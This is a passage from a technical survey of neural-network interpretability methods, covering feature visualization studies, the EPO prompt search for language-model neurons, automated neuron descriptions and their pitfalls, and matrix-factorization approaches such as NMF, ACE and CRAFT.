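Both experiments used GoogLeNet. There was some reason to expect clearer units in larger networks, since with more units there is less need to store several features in each. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the photograph test on nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and about 76,000 of the responses passed its quality checks.

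Units were no easier to understand in larger networks or in networks trained on more data. With dataset examples, people scored about 80% for every network, and they scored lower on two of the newest designs, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet. Generated images helped less than dataset examples in all nine networks. They were most useful for GoogLeNet and for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, but dataset examples were still much more useful for both.

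The low scores for newer networks may be partly due to how the images were generated. Zimmermann and colleagues used the recipe from *Feature Visualization*, which had been refined on GoogLeNet, and adjusted only the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network. Fel's group showed the same year that this recipe works poorly on deep networks, but the recipe can't explain the result for GoogLeNet itself.

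The study also included a slightly harder test for two of the networks, both versions of ResNet-50. The queries were photographs at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, a level that about one photograph in a hundred exceeds, rather than the most extreme photographs in ImageNet. The references stayed the same. Scores with generated images fell almost to chance, and scores with dataset examples also dropped sharply.

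This test would be unfair if the less extreme photographs activated the unit for a different reason. The researchers checked the distribution of activations for signs of this, such as a separate peak at the top, and found one smooth peak that tapered off. Participants had apparently learned what the strongest examples looked like but not much about how the unit responds to other images.

### Scoring units without people

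Tests with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the query photographs with high and low activation, E⁺ and E⁻ the two sets of references, and s the average similarity between a query and a set. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

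p = σ(α · [(s(q⁺,E⁺) − s(q⁺,E⁻)) − (s(q⁻,E⁺) − s(q⁻,E⁻))])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability and α sets how decisive a given difference is. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating references and 0.4 to the weakly activating ones, while q⁻ has 0.45 to both. The number in square brackets is then 0.2, and with α = 10 the probability is 0.88. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 such trials.

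The score correlated with the human results at 0.98 for whole networks and 0.80 for single units. Because each unit had only about 30 human answers, even a perfect score would have reached only about 0.82 for single units. The researchers then used the score to choose untested units in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 that were predicted to be easiest and hardest. The 236 new participants who took the test did best on the units with the highest scores and worst on those with the lowest.

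Because the method didn't need human participants, it could cover more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. In a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained themselves, the score rose steeply during the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learned simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaced them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise.

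These main results use dataset examples, so they don't measure the quality of generated images. But some networks have a sizeable group of units that score barely above chance even with real photographs, which shows that the method used to generate an image isn't always the reason it is confusing.

The score's success also suggests that participants in the original test may be matching appearances, without forming any idea of what the unit detects. DreamSim has no information about the unit beyond the references and compares only how pictures look, yet it predicts human performance almost as well as the noise allows. *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a research overview from a group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a plan to train networks partly to improve the score. Such training could make units' top photographs look more alike, but researchers would need new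 tests with people to learn whether anyone understands the network better.

### Whether the network processes the images like photographs

The network's own activations provide a different kind of evidence. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its behaviour on natural images hardly changes. They then tested an unaltered network for a similar mismatch, using a sanity check like those that had exposed faults in several kinds of saliency map.

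Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on GoogLeNet with images generated for its classes, because it's clear what a class unit should respond to. If an image generated for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats, in the earlier layers as well as at the end. They ran both kinds of image through the network and compared the activations in each layer by their Spearman correlation, which is high when the layer's units, ordered from weakest to strongest activation, come in a similar order for both images.

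A score of 1 means that a generated image is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other, and a score of 0 means that it is only as similar to them as photographs of different classes are. Suppose that in some layer two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.5, photographs of a cat and an aeroplane 0.3, and a cat photograph and a generated cat 0.35. The generated cat then scores (0.35 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25.

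The scores were close to 0 in about the first two thirds of the layers, where a generated image of a cat produced activations no more similar to those from cat photographs than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas did. Similarity rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how the network processes natural images.

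That conclusion is a little too strong. Photographs of aeroplanes resemble one another partly because most contain sky, which a good visualization might leave out because the unit doesn't detect it. Such an image would score below 1 without being wrong. But missing backgrounds don't explain scores near 0 well, particularly in the middle layers, which *Feature Visualization* describes as detecting parts of objects. In those layers, a generated cat with recognisable ears should have something in common with real cats. The rise in scores near the final layers is less reassuring than it seems, because the search maximizes the class unit, and the layers just before it have to give that unit a high value.

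The check covers only one method, one network and class units. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it to anyone who proposes a new method, but point out that passing it wouldn't prove a method trustworthy. This applies especially to VITAL, because it optimizes images to match the activations of real photographs, which is very close to what the check measures.

### Why a maximum leaves so much open

Geirhos and colleagues also ask whether a better version of activation maximization could solve the problem. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect search that finds the inputs with the highest and lowest activation, together with both values, and ask how well someone could then predict f(x) for a new input x.

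Two functions of a single number between 0 and 1 show the difficulty. Both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and each consists of two straight pieces. The first, f, passes through (0.9, 0.1), so it stays low and then climbs steeply. The second, g, passes through (0.1, 0.9), so it climbs steeply and then levels off. At x = 0.5 their values are

f(0.5) = 0.1 · (0.5 / 0.9) ≈ 0.06

g(0.5) = 0.9 + 0.1 · (0.4 / 0.9) ≈ 0.94

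A perfect visualization shows the same thing for both functions: the minimum is at 0 and the maximum is at 1. Someone who sees only this can't tell whether the activation at 0.5 is near the bottom or the top of the range. Guessing 0.5 gives an error of 0.44 for either function, and any other guess gives a larger error for one of them. Moving the bends closer to the corners brings the error as close to 0.5 as one likes. Each function is simple enough for a network with two ReLU neurons to compute.

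The general theorem likewise shows that no use of the visualization can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum, which limits the error to half the range. This holds for neural networks in general, for networks trained in the usual way to minimize their average error, and for functions that only increase. In these cases, the visualization can't even reliably show whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

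Even when a function is known to be a plain weighted sum, its minimum and maximum don't determine it unless it has only one input. With two inputs between 0 and 1, the sums 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ and 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ both have their minimum at (0, 0) and their maximum at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) the first gives 0.25 and the second gives 0.75. In the earlier example of a single ReLU unit, the best input revealed the proportions of the weights only because the input had a fixed length. When each pixel has its own upper and lower limit, the best input sets every pixel to one of its limits, which reveals only the sign of each weight.

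The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that real units behave as awkwardly as f and g. Researchers also usually have more to go on than one maximum and one minimum, such as several varied images or the results of other experiments. The argument applies equally to the most activating photographs, since they also come from the top of the range. The results at the 99th percentile suggest that the problem also arises in practice, because people who had seen the extremes, whether generated or real, were much worse at predicting responses only slightly below them.

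### When the highest activation isn't the clearest image

Researchers can rarely check a visualization of a hidden unit against a known answer. Bladon and Bent's study of a brain-response model comes closer than most, because neuroscientists already know roughly what several regions of the visual cortex respond to. The model, TRIBE v2, predicts brain activity at about 20,000 points on the cortex from the activations of a video network. Bladon and Bent generated still images for seven regions, using five random starting points for each region. To make the images specific to a region, they maximized its predicted activity minus the average over the rest of the cortex.

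Most of the results matched expectations. The images for early visual areas contained small edges, those for later areas contained larger curves, and all five images for a face-selective region contained features such as eyes, noses or mouths. The images for a region that responds to scenes and buildings showed only sets of straight lines, which Bladon and Bent declined to interpret as architecture. One image, made for area V3, produced a higher predicted response in neighbouring V4 (0.25) than in V3 (0.18).

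In the face region, the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. Similarly, a colour image reached 0.343 and a greyscale one 0.339, but the colour image had a fine pink and teal texture over the face. Something other than a clearer face had evidently raised the prediction so far above the score of a real photograph, though Bladon and Bent tested only one photograph.

Bladon and Bent therefore advise choosing a representative image by looking at several results instead of taking the one with the highest activation. The evidence for this is thin, because they judged clarity by eye and the clearest face was one they had swapped in for another result. A researcher who follows the advice and expects a unit to detect faces may also pick the most face-like of five images, and its resemblance to a face is then no longer good evidence that the unit detects faces. Showing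 all five images avoids this problem, and in this case all five support that interpretation.

Diffusion models raise a related problem, because a component inside one can be active at some denoising steps and inactive at others. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies feature visualization to such components in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For one of them, the strongest visualization came from a step where the component was active less often on the dataset. A visualization reflects how strongly an optimizer can activate a component, not how often the component is active in normal use.

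### How researchers can still use the images

Geirhos and colleagues still advise using feature visualization to form hypotheses about what a unit does, but not to confirm them. A generated image of footballs and golf balls is a good reason to suspect that a unit detects balls, but the researcher should then test the idea on photographs of balls, of round fruit and of the grass around a football. If the image was misleading, the researcher loses some time but doesn't reach a false conclusion.

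They also recommend always combining the images with other methods, including dataset examples, as Olah and colleagues had advised. A photograph can show that an odd texture is fur, and a generated image can raise doubts about whether the unit responds to a background that all the photographs share. But the experimental support for combining them is weak. In the covered-square test, people who saw five dataset examples and four generated images did no better than those who saw only one kind. Dataset examples aren't always a safe fallback either, because someone who controls the network can manipulate them too.

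The more ambitious proposal is to design networks so that more is known about them in advance. For example, if a designer forces part of a network to be more nearly linear, fewer functions fit the same visualization. This addresses the theorem directly but does not help with existing networks.

Better generation methods may still make generated images useful for showing what a unit does, but the evidence on them is incomplete. Zhou and colleagues argue that the hand-designed regularizers on which older methods depend may introduce biases from outside the network. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL again beat existing visualization methods in a second user study, which followed a protocol from earlier research. VITAL still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements, such as the parts of an ambulance. Beating other generated images also doesn't show that it would beat dataset photographs,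 which outperformed the 2017 method in all nine networks.

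## Finding what a unit in a language model responds to

Gradient ascent can turn noise into a picture because pixel values can change by tiny amounts and the result is still an image. A text prompt consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so changing "dog" slightly toward "cat" doesn't produce another word. The network converts each token into an embedding, which is a vector of numbers, and a researcher can run gradient ascent on that vector. But the result usually matches no token, and the nearest real token may hardly activate the unit.

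Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a unit computes max(0, x + y − 1.2). If x and y must stay between 0 and 1, the embedding (1, 1) maximizes the activation at 0.8. But this embedding matches neither token, and both tokens give an activation of 0. Bäuerle and Wexler (2018) encountered this problem when they tried feature visualization on BERT, a Google language model, in *What does BERT dream of?*

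### Searching over tokens

In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) search only among real tokens. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), uses the gradient to suggest which tokens to try, then runs the model to measure their effect.

The strongest input is often gibberish, much as an unrestrained image search gives speckle. EPO therefore subtracts a penalty for improbable text:

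score = f(t) − λ · H(t)

Here f(t) is the unit's activation for the prompt t, and H(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, averaged over its tokens. A token's cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it based on the tokens before it. Lower values of H(t) mean more natural text.

A prompt can be scored by its activation minus λ times its cross-entropy. For one neuron, the readable prompt "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, while the garbled prompt "appellees were each individually operated - example fo ple," has an activation of 8.45 and a cross-entropy of 6.96. The garbled prompt scores higher when λ = 0.1 (7.75 against 6.99), and the readable one scores higher when λ = 1 (3.86 against 1.49).

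The best λ varies from unit to unit, so EPO works on eight prompts at once, with eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10:

1. Start with random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each position in each prompt, use the gradient to shortlist 512 replacement tokens.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token for a shortlisted one.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants and keep the best one for each λ.
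5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt, which helps the search escape from dead ends.

The resulting prompts range from readable ones with modest activations to garbled ones with high activations. A run takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. That is fast enough for a few units, but a single pass through a corpus can cover thousands of units at once.

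Thompson and his co-authors tested EPO on the language model Pythia-12B. When they maximized the logit for "dog", they had to ban prompts containing that word, because the search often repeated it. With the ban, the search found the prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", which made "dog" the most likely next token.

The most closely studied neuron, neuron 5 in layer 10, responds to phrases such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". EPO's prompts also showed that the misspelling "exmaple" activates it and that combinations such as "ie example, if" activate it strongly. Finding such triggers in ordinary text would take a very large corpus. At a cross-entropy of 4, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. However, the highest activation varied from 2.4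 to 10.2 across 60 runs with different random starts, so a single run could easily have missed what the neuron responds to.

Thompson's group compared EPO with a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile, using 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers. EPO reached higher values when any prompt was allowed, but the dataset examples did slightly better once EPO's prompts had to have a cross-entropy below 6. EPO's main advantage therefore seems to be in finding unusual text.

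Other researchers have since applied EPO to the components of sparse autoencoders. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature* reports that the generated prompts mostly match what the top dataset examples suggest. *ContextBench* (2025) introduces two variants meant to produce more fluent text. One regularly asks a language model for new versions of the prompts, and the other keeps the tokens that activate the component most strongly while a second model rewrites the text around them. *ADAPT* (2026) reports better results than earlier methods on components from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

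### Descriptions written by a language model

Most work on language models uses dataset examples instead, and has another language model summarise them. The usual procedure is:

1. Run a corpus through the model and record the unit's activation at every token.
2. Collect the passages that activate the unit most, often with some that activate it less.
3. Mark the activating tokens and ask a language model, the explainer, what they have in common.
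4. Give the explainer's description to a second model, the simulator, and ask it to predict the unit's activations on other passages.
5. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe what each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 MLP neurons responds to, and then to predict the neuron's activations from that description. They scored each description by the correlation between predicted and real activations. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and that over 1,000 scored at least 0.8 but most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did.

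Atkinson and Feucht (2024) add in their university class notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that scores fell in later layers and fell steeply in larger models. In layer 10, the average was 0.147 on a mixture of top and random passages. Bills and colleagues then searched for directions that were easier to describe by alternately writing a description and adjusting the direction to fit the description's predictions. This raised the average in that layer to 0.718. The result shows that describable directions exist, but it doesn't establish whether the network uses them.

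The team also ran a stricter test, in which they replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed, compared with replacing them with the neuron's average activation. A score of 1 means the output stays the same, and 0 means the description does no better than the average. They mostly relied on correlation because this test takes a lot of compute.

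Several recent papers use only yes-or-no predictions. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), a language model reads a description and a list of passages, and picks the passages where the unit should activate. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) mixes 10 of a unit's strongest activations with 15 random ones and has a model mark which fit the description. Costs have also fallen. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimates that its pipeline, using the model Llama 3.1, would describe 1.5 million components of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

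### One neuron in several datasets

A description that predicts activations well on new passages can still depend on the corpus used to write it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated a neuron in each of several datasets. The top sentences for neuron 221 seemed to share a clear meaning in one dataset and a different one in another. Annotators found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron. Random directions showed the same effect, so studying other directions instead of neurons doesn't remove the problem.

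Suppose a unit's activation is x + y, where x is high for sentences about sport and y is high for sentences about law. In a corpus of match reports, the sentences that activate it most are all about sport, and in a corpus of court judgments they are all about law. If the description "sport" comes from the match reports, it will also score well on further match reports, so a different corpus is needed to discover that the unit also responds to law.

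Bolukbasi's group attribute the illusion partly to common corpora, which cover only narrow slices of English, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space, where sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Some sentences must lie furthest along any direction, even a meaningless one, and if those sentences are close together, they will look as if they share a concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking a unit on several datasets. This makes the illusion less likely, but a meaning absent from all of them will still go unnoticed. Generated prompts can help because they aren't drawn from a corpus.

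### Too broad, too narrow or right only at the top

EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. A description can also fit the highest activations but not the lower ones.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured the first two faults in 300 of the GPT-2 XL descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted each description, and the researchers put them into sentences and found that the neuron activated for 64% of them. They also searched a corpus for text that activated the neuron, and the description covered only 50% of that text.

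A description can be both too broad and too narrow. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Correlation can miss that a description is too broad, because the counterexamples are rare. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". On four tokens, "2000", "2001" and two other words, the real activations are 10, 0, 0 and 0. The simulator predicts 5, 5, 0 and 0, and the correlation is 0.58. If the test passages don't contain "2001", the correlation is 1. Huang and colleagues point out that the original scores used five top passages and five random ones. If 1% of passages contain "2001", the five random ones have only about a 5% chance of including it. Yes-or-no tests with random passages have the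 same weakness.

The remedy is to look for counterexamples deliberately. Bills and colleagues raised their descriptions' scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measuring the neuron's activations on them and revising the description. SASC, a method from 2023, has a language model write new text to fit the description and compares the unit's activations on that text and on unrelated text. On artificial units with known meanings, SASC found the right description 88% of the time, but only about 67% with a restricted corpus or a lot of added noise.

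Some descriptions are too vague to test this way. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL descriptions contain the words "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to reject vague descriptions such as "important words", along with units whose activating text has unrelated meanings. The remaining descriptions should be more reliable, but the rejected units are still unexplained.

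An explainer that sees only a few similar passages may describe a unit too narrowly, by naming a detail the passages happen to share. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore instructs the explainer to write descriptions that are specific but don't exclude most of the examples. This instruction doesn't help if the unit responds to several unrelated things.

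*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) allows five descriptions per unit. PRISM takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the unit's activations, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses these lists to group the passages into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster from the 20 passages that activate the unit most strongly. If the unit has one meaning, the five descriptions should be similar. One GPT-2 XL neuron has the label "possibly monosemantic" in OpenAI's data, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

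PRISM scores a description by having a language model write passages that fit it. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a random one of these passages activates the unit more than a random control passage does. Chance level is 0.5. The single descriptions in the comparison come from Bills and colleagues for GPT-2 XL and from Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) for the other models.

| Units | Single description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
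|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small sparse autoencoder components | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma sparse autoencoder components | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The 0.85 for GPT-2 XL looks like a large improvement partly because it counts only the highest-scoring of five descriptions. When the researchers gave neurons descriptions of other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The true descriptions score well above that, so PRISM's descriptions do carry information. On average, though, they are no better than a single description, and if all five were accurate, the average should be high too.

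The scores for sparse autoencoder components are close to chance with either method. The PRISM paper takes this as evidence that neurons are easier to interpret reliably. Another possible reason for the low scores is that PRISM ranks passages by average activation over 512 tokens, which may not suit a component that activates on only one or two of them.

**A description of a unit may be right only at its highest activations.** Above an activation of 5, the "example" neuron in Pythia responds almost only to phrases about examples, but many unrelated prompts produce activations up to 5. People who had studied the photographs that most activated an image unit had similar trouble with photographs that activated it slightly less. PRISM doesn't solve this problem, because all its passages come from the top 1% of activations.

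Researchers can include weaker activations when they write and score descriptions. OpenAI released samples from several activation levels for each GPT-2 XL neuron, as well as the top passages. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* groups passages by how strongly they activate a unit and asks a language model to predict which level a group comes from. A description that fits only the strongest passages should do badly on this test.

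### What a description leaves out

Even an accurate description of what activates a unit doesn't explain what effect the unit then has. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the GPT-2 XL descriptions could identify neurons that affect the output. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced some neurons' activations with those from the same prompt about the year 2000. If those neurons encode the year, the model should output 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the model contained suitable neurons that the descriptions did not identify.

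*ADAG* (2026) uses a language model to write two separate descriptions of a neuron, one of the text that activates it and one of the continuations it contributes to.

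## Reducing activations to a few components

Describing one unit accurately is of limited use when a layer has 528 units and many of their activations are correlated. Dimensionality reduction describes the layer with fewer numbers. Researchers use it to split a layer's activations into a few components, which they can visualize the same way they visualize units, and to draw maps in which each input is a point and similar inputs lie close together.

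### From a block to two small tables

The first step is to flatten the block of activations. In mixed4d, which is 14 by 14 by 528, this gives a table A with 196 rows, one for each position, and 528 columns, one for each channel. A factorization then approximates A by the product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ U · Vᵀ

Each column of V is a component, which is a list of 528 channel weights and therefore a direction in activation space. Each row of U gives the strength of each component at one position. With six components, U has 1,176 entries and V has 3,168, compared with 103,488 activations. The 196 strengths of one component, arranged on the 14 by 14 grid, form a heatmap of where that component is present.

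The usual aim is to minimize the sum of the squared differences between A and U·Vᵀ. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, point out that several popular methods share this aim and differ only in the constraints they put on the two tables:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the components to have length one and to be at right angles to one another.
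- Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) requires every entry of U and V to be zero or more.
- K-means clustering requires each row of U to contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so each position belongs to exactly one component.
- A sparse autoencoder limits how many entries in each row of U can differ from zero, and computes them with a small neural network.

### One table factorized in two ways

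A table with four positions and three channels is small enough to work through by hand. PCA normally starts by subtracting each channel's average (here 1.5, 1.5 and 2.25), but NMF does not.

| Position | Activations | NMF strengths | PCA strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−2.19, −0.87) |
| 2 | (4, 2, 0) | (2, 0) | (−3.21, 1.12) |
| 3 | (0, 1, 3) | (0, 1) | (1.41, −1.04) |
| 4 | (0, 2, 6) | (0, 2) | (3.99, 0.79) |

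The NMF components are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). Position 4, for example, is 0 times the first component plus 2 times the second, which gives (0, 2, 6). The strengths are easy to read. Positions 1 and 2 contain the first component, positions 3 and 4 contain the second, and each component is twice as strong at the later of its two positions.

The PCA components, (−0.52, 0.02, 0.85) and (0.74, 0.51, 0.44), also reproduce the table exactly, apart from rounding, and the first accounts for 90% of the variance. But no position contains the first component as a pattern, because it is a contrast between channel 3 and channel 1. Position 1 contains only one pattern, but PCA describes it as the average minus some of both components, so its zero in channel 3 comes from a cancellation (2.25 − 1.87 − 0.38 = 0). An image generated for the first component would show only one end of the contrast. Which end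 is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both a component and its strengths leaves their product unchanged.

Dropping the second component also gives the approximation of position 2 a value of −0.49 in channel 3, which a ReLU can't output. Fel and colleagues list such impossible reconstructions among PCA's drawbacks. They add that PCA can miss a component that hardly varies. If every image in a set of dog photographs shows the head, the head contributes little to the variance, although it may matter a great deal to the classification.

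K-means has the opposite weakness. Its two components for this table are the averages (3, 1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5, 4.5), so it describes positions 1 and 2 identically, and it would have to assign a position with both patterns to only one component.

In the small table, NMF has only one exact solution with two components, apart from changes in scale and order, because each pattern appears alone at some positions. A unique solution is rarely guaranteed for real tables. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) notes that the factorization is generally not unique and that finding the best one is computationally hard. Programs therefore hold one of the two factor tables fixed while they solve for the other, then swap, repeating until the error stops falling. The result is a local minimum that can depend on the starting values.

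### How the methods compare on real activations

*A Holistic Approach* compares the three older methods on the last layer before the output in three image networks, using 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. The results for ResNet50 were:

| | PCA | NMF | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Share of strengths equal to zero | 0% | 44% | 95% |
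| Change in components between subsets of images | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The order was the same in the other two networks on all three measures. PCA is mathematically guaranteed to have the lowest error for a given number of components. NMF's error was close to PCA's, many of its strengths were zero, and its components changed much less when the researchers used different subsets of the images. Olah and colleagues had chosen NMF five years earlier in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They found its groups less efficient but, in their experience, more independent and more meaningful.

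Other methods can recover some kinds of structure better than NMF. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built 28 artificial edge filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase (which side of the edge is dark). They then checked which methods could recover these three properties from the filters' activations. PCA found frequency and phase but not angle, and NMF found none of the three. Independent component analysis (ICA) found all three. It looks for components whose strengths are statistically independent and doesn't require the components to be perpendicular.

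Dey and colleagues then tried PCA and ICA, with 16 components each, on GoogLeNet's first two layers, where earlier studies of single neurons had suggested seven properties to look for. ICA found all seven in both layers, while PCA found five in the first and six in the second. They judged the matches by looking at generated images, and they warn that people notice a property more readily when they expect it. The test on artificial filters was less exposed to this bias because the answers were known. A group of filters together covers the range of edge angles, and there is no reason to expect that adding up non-negative parts would recover the angle.

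### What to factorize

The table doesn't have to contain activations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes three options, depending on what the researcher wants to know. Consider three channels at one position and a class logit:

| Channel | Activation | Gradient of the logit | Attribution (activation × gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |

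Factorizing the activations prioritizes what the network detected, so channel A counts most. Factorizing the gradients prioritizes what would change the output, so channel C counts most even though it is inactive. Factorizing the attributions prioritizes what produced the present output, so channel B counts most. A researcher can also balance the three. Gradients and attributions can be negative, so non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) needs some adjustment before it can be applied to them.

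Olah and colleagues factorized activations for their main example, and warned that the groups explain the network's behaviour on only one image, so each new image needs its own set. In the small table's example, if a second photograph has a position with activations (0, 5, 0), the best non-negative combination of the old components (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) is (1.84, 1.33, 1.22). This misses most of the activity in channel 2 and adds activity to channels 1 and 3, which were silent. In the first photograph, channel 2 never fired without one of the others, so the factorization did not give it a separate component.

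The groups for neighbouring layers of one image don't automatically fit together either. To find groups in an earlier layer that build up into the groups of a later one, Olah's team first computed how much each earlier neuron contributed to each later group. They then divided each neuron's activation among the groups in proportion to those contributions, and factorized the larger table that resulted. If a fur channel contributes to "dog" in one place and to "cat" in another, the method tends to put the two places in separate groups. The team was not confident that this was the best method.

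### Components shared by many images

A component is useful for more than one image only if it comes from a table that covers many images. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) built such a table with ACE, a method for finding recurring visual elements, such as wheels or fur, in the images of one class.

ACE segments each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network and records the activations of a late layer. K-means then groups segments with similar activations, and ACE discards those far from the centre of their group. In the experiments, 50 images per class, or 7,250 segments, were enough.

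A cluster that recurs in a class may still have no effect on the output, so ACE scores each cluster with an existing method called TCAV. TCAV trains a simple classifier to separate the cluster's segments from random ones, which yields a direction in activation space. The score is the share of the class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's output for that class. For police vans, the lettering on the vehicle was important, but the asphalt that appears in almost every photograph was not.

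Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes in Inception-V3, a successor of GoogLeNet. Thirty people picked the odd one out of six images correctly 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for groups labelled by hand. Removing a class's five most important clusters made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. The most important cluster for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and 48 of 50 training images the researchers inspected contained a jersey.

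*CRAFT* criticizes several of these steps. Each segment can belong to only one cluster, discarding outliers loses information, and the plain filling around an odd-shaped segment may itself affect the activations. CRAFT replaces segments with ordinary rectangular crops and k-means with NMF:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it assigns wrongly.
2. Cut random crops from them and enlarge each crop to the input size.
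3. Record the activations of a late layer and average each channel over all positions.
4. Factorize the table of crops by channels with NMF.
5. For a new image, keep the components fixed and solve only for its strengths.

Averaging over positions treats grass at the top of a picture the same as grass at the bottom. Step 5 makes the components reusable on new images. For example, if the components are again (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), a new image with averages (2, 2, 3) has strengths (1, 1), so it contains both patterns. The warning from 2018 still applies to an image that contains something absent from all the crops.

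Some components are hard to interpret because late layers merge different things that belong to the same class. For these, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the component is strongest and repeats the factorization in an earlier layer, where the network has not yet merged those things. This splits one component for "parachute" into several more specific ones. When 73 people judged whether a crop fitted better with a sub-component or its parent, they chose the sub-component about three quarters of the time.

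CRAFT also measures importance differently, because gradients in large networks are noisy and TCAV depends on them. It multiplies each component's strengths by a random number m between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the altered strengths, runs the rest of the network and records the output Y. The importance of component i is its total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all m except mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

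The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every other component is held fixed. If Y = 3m₁ + m₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If Y = m₁ · m₂, so that each component matters only when the other is present, both indices are 0.57. They add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the two components. In a test on more than 100,000 images, deleting components in order of Sobol index lowered the class score faster than deleting them in order of TCAV score.

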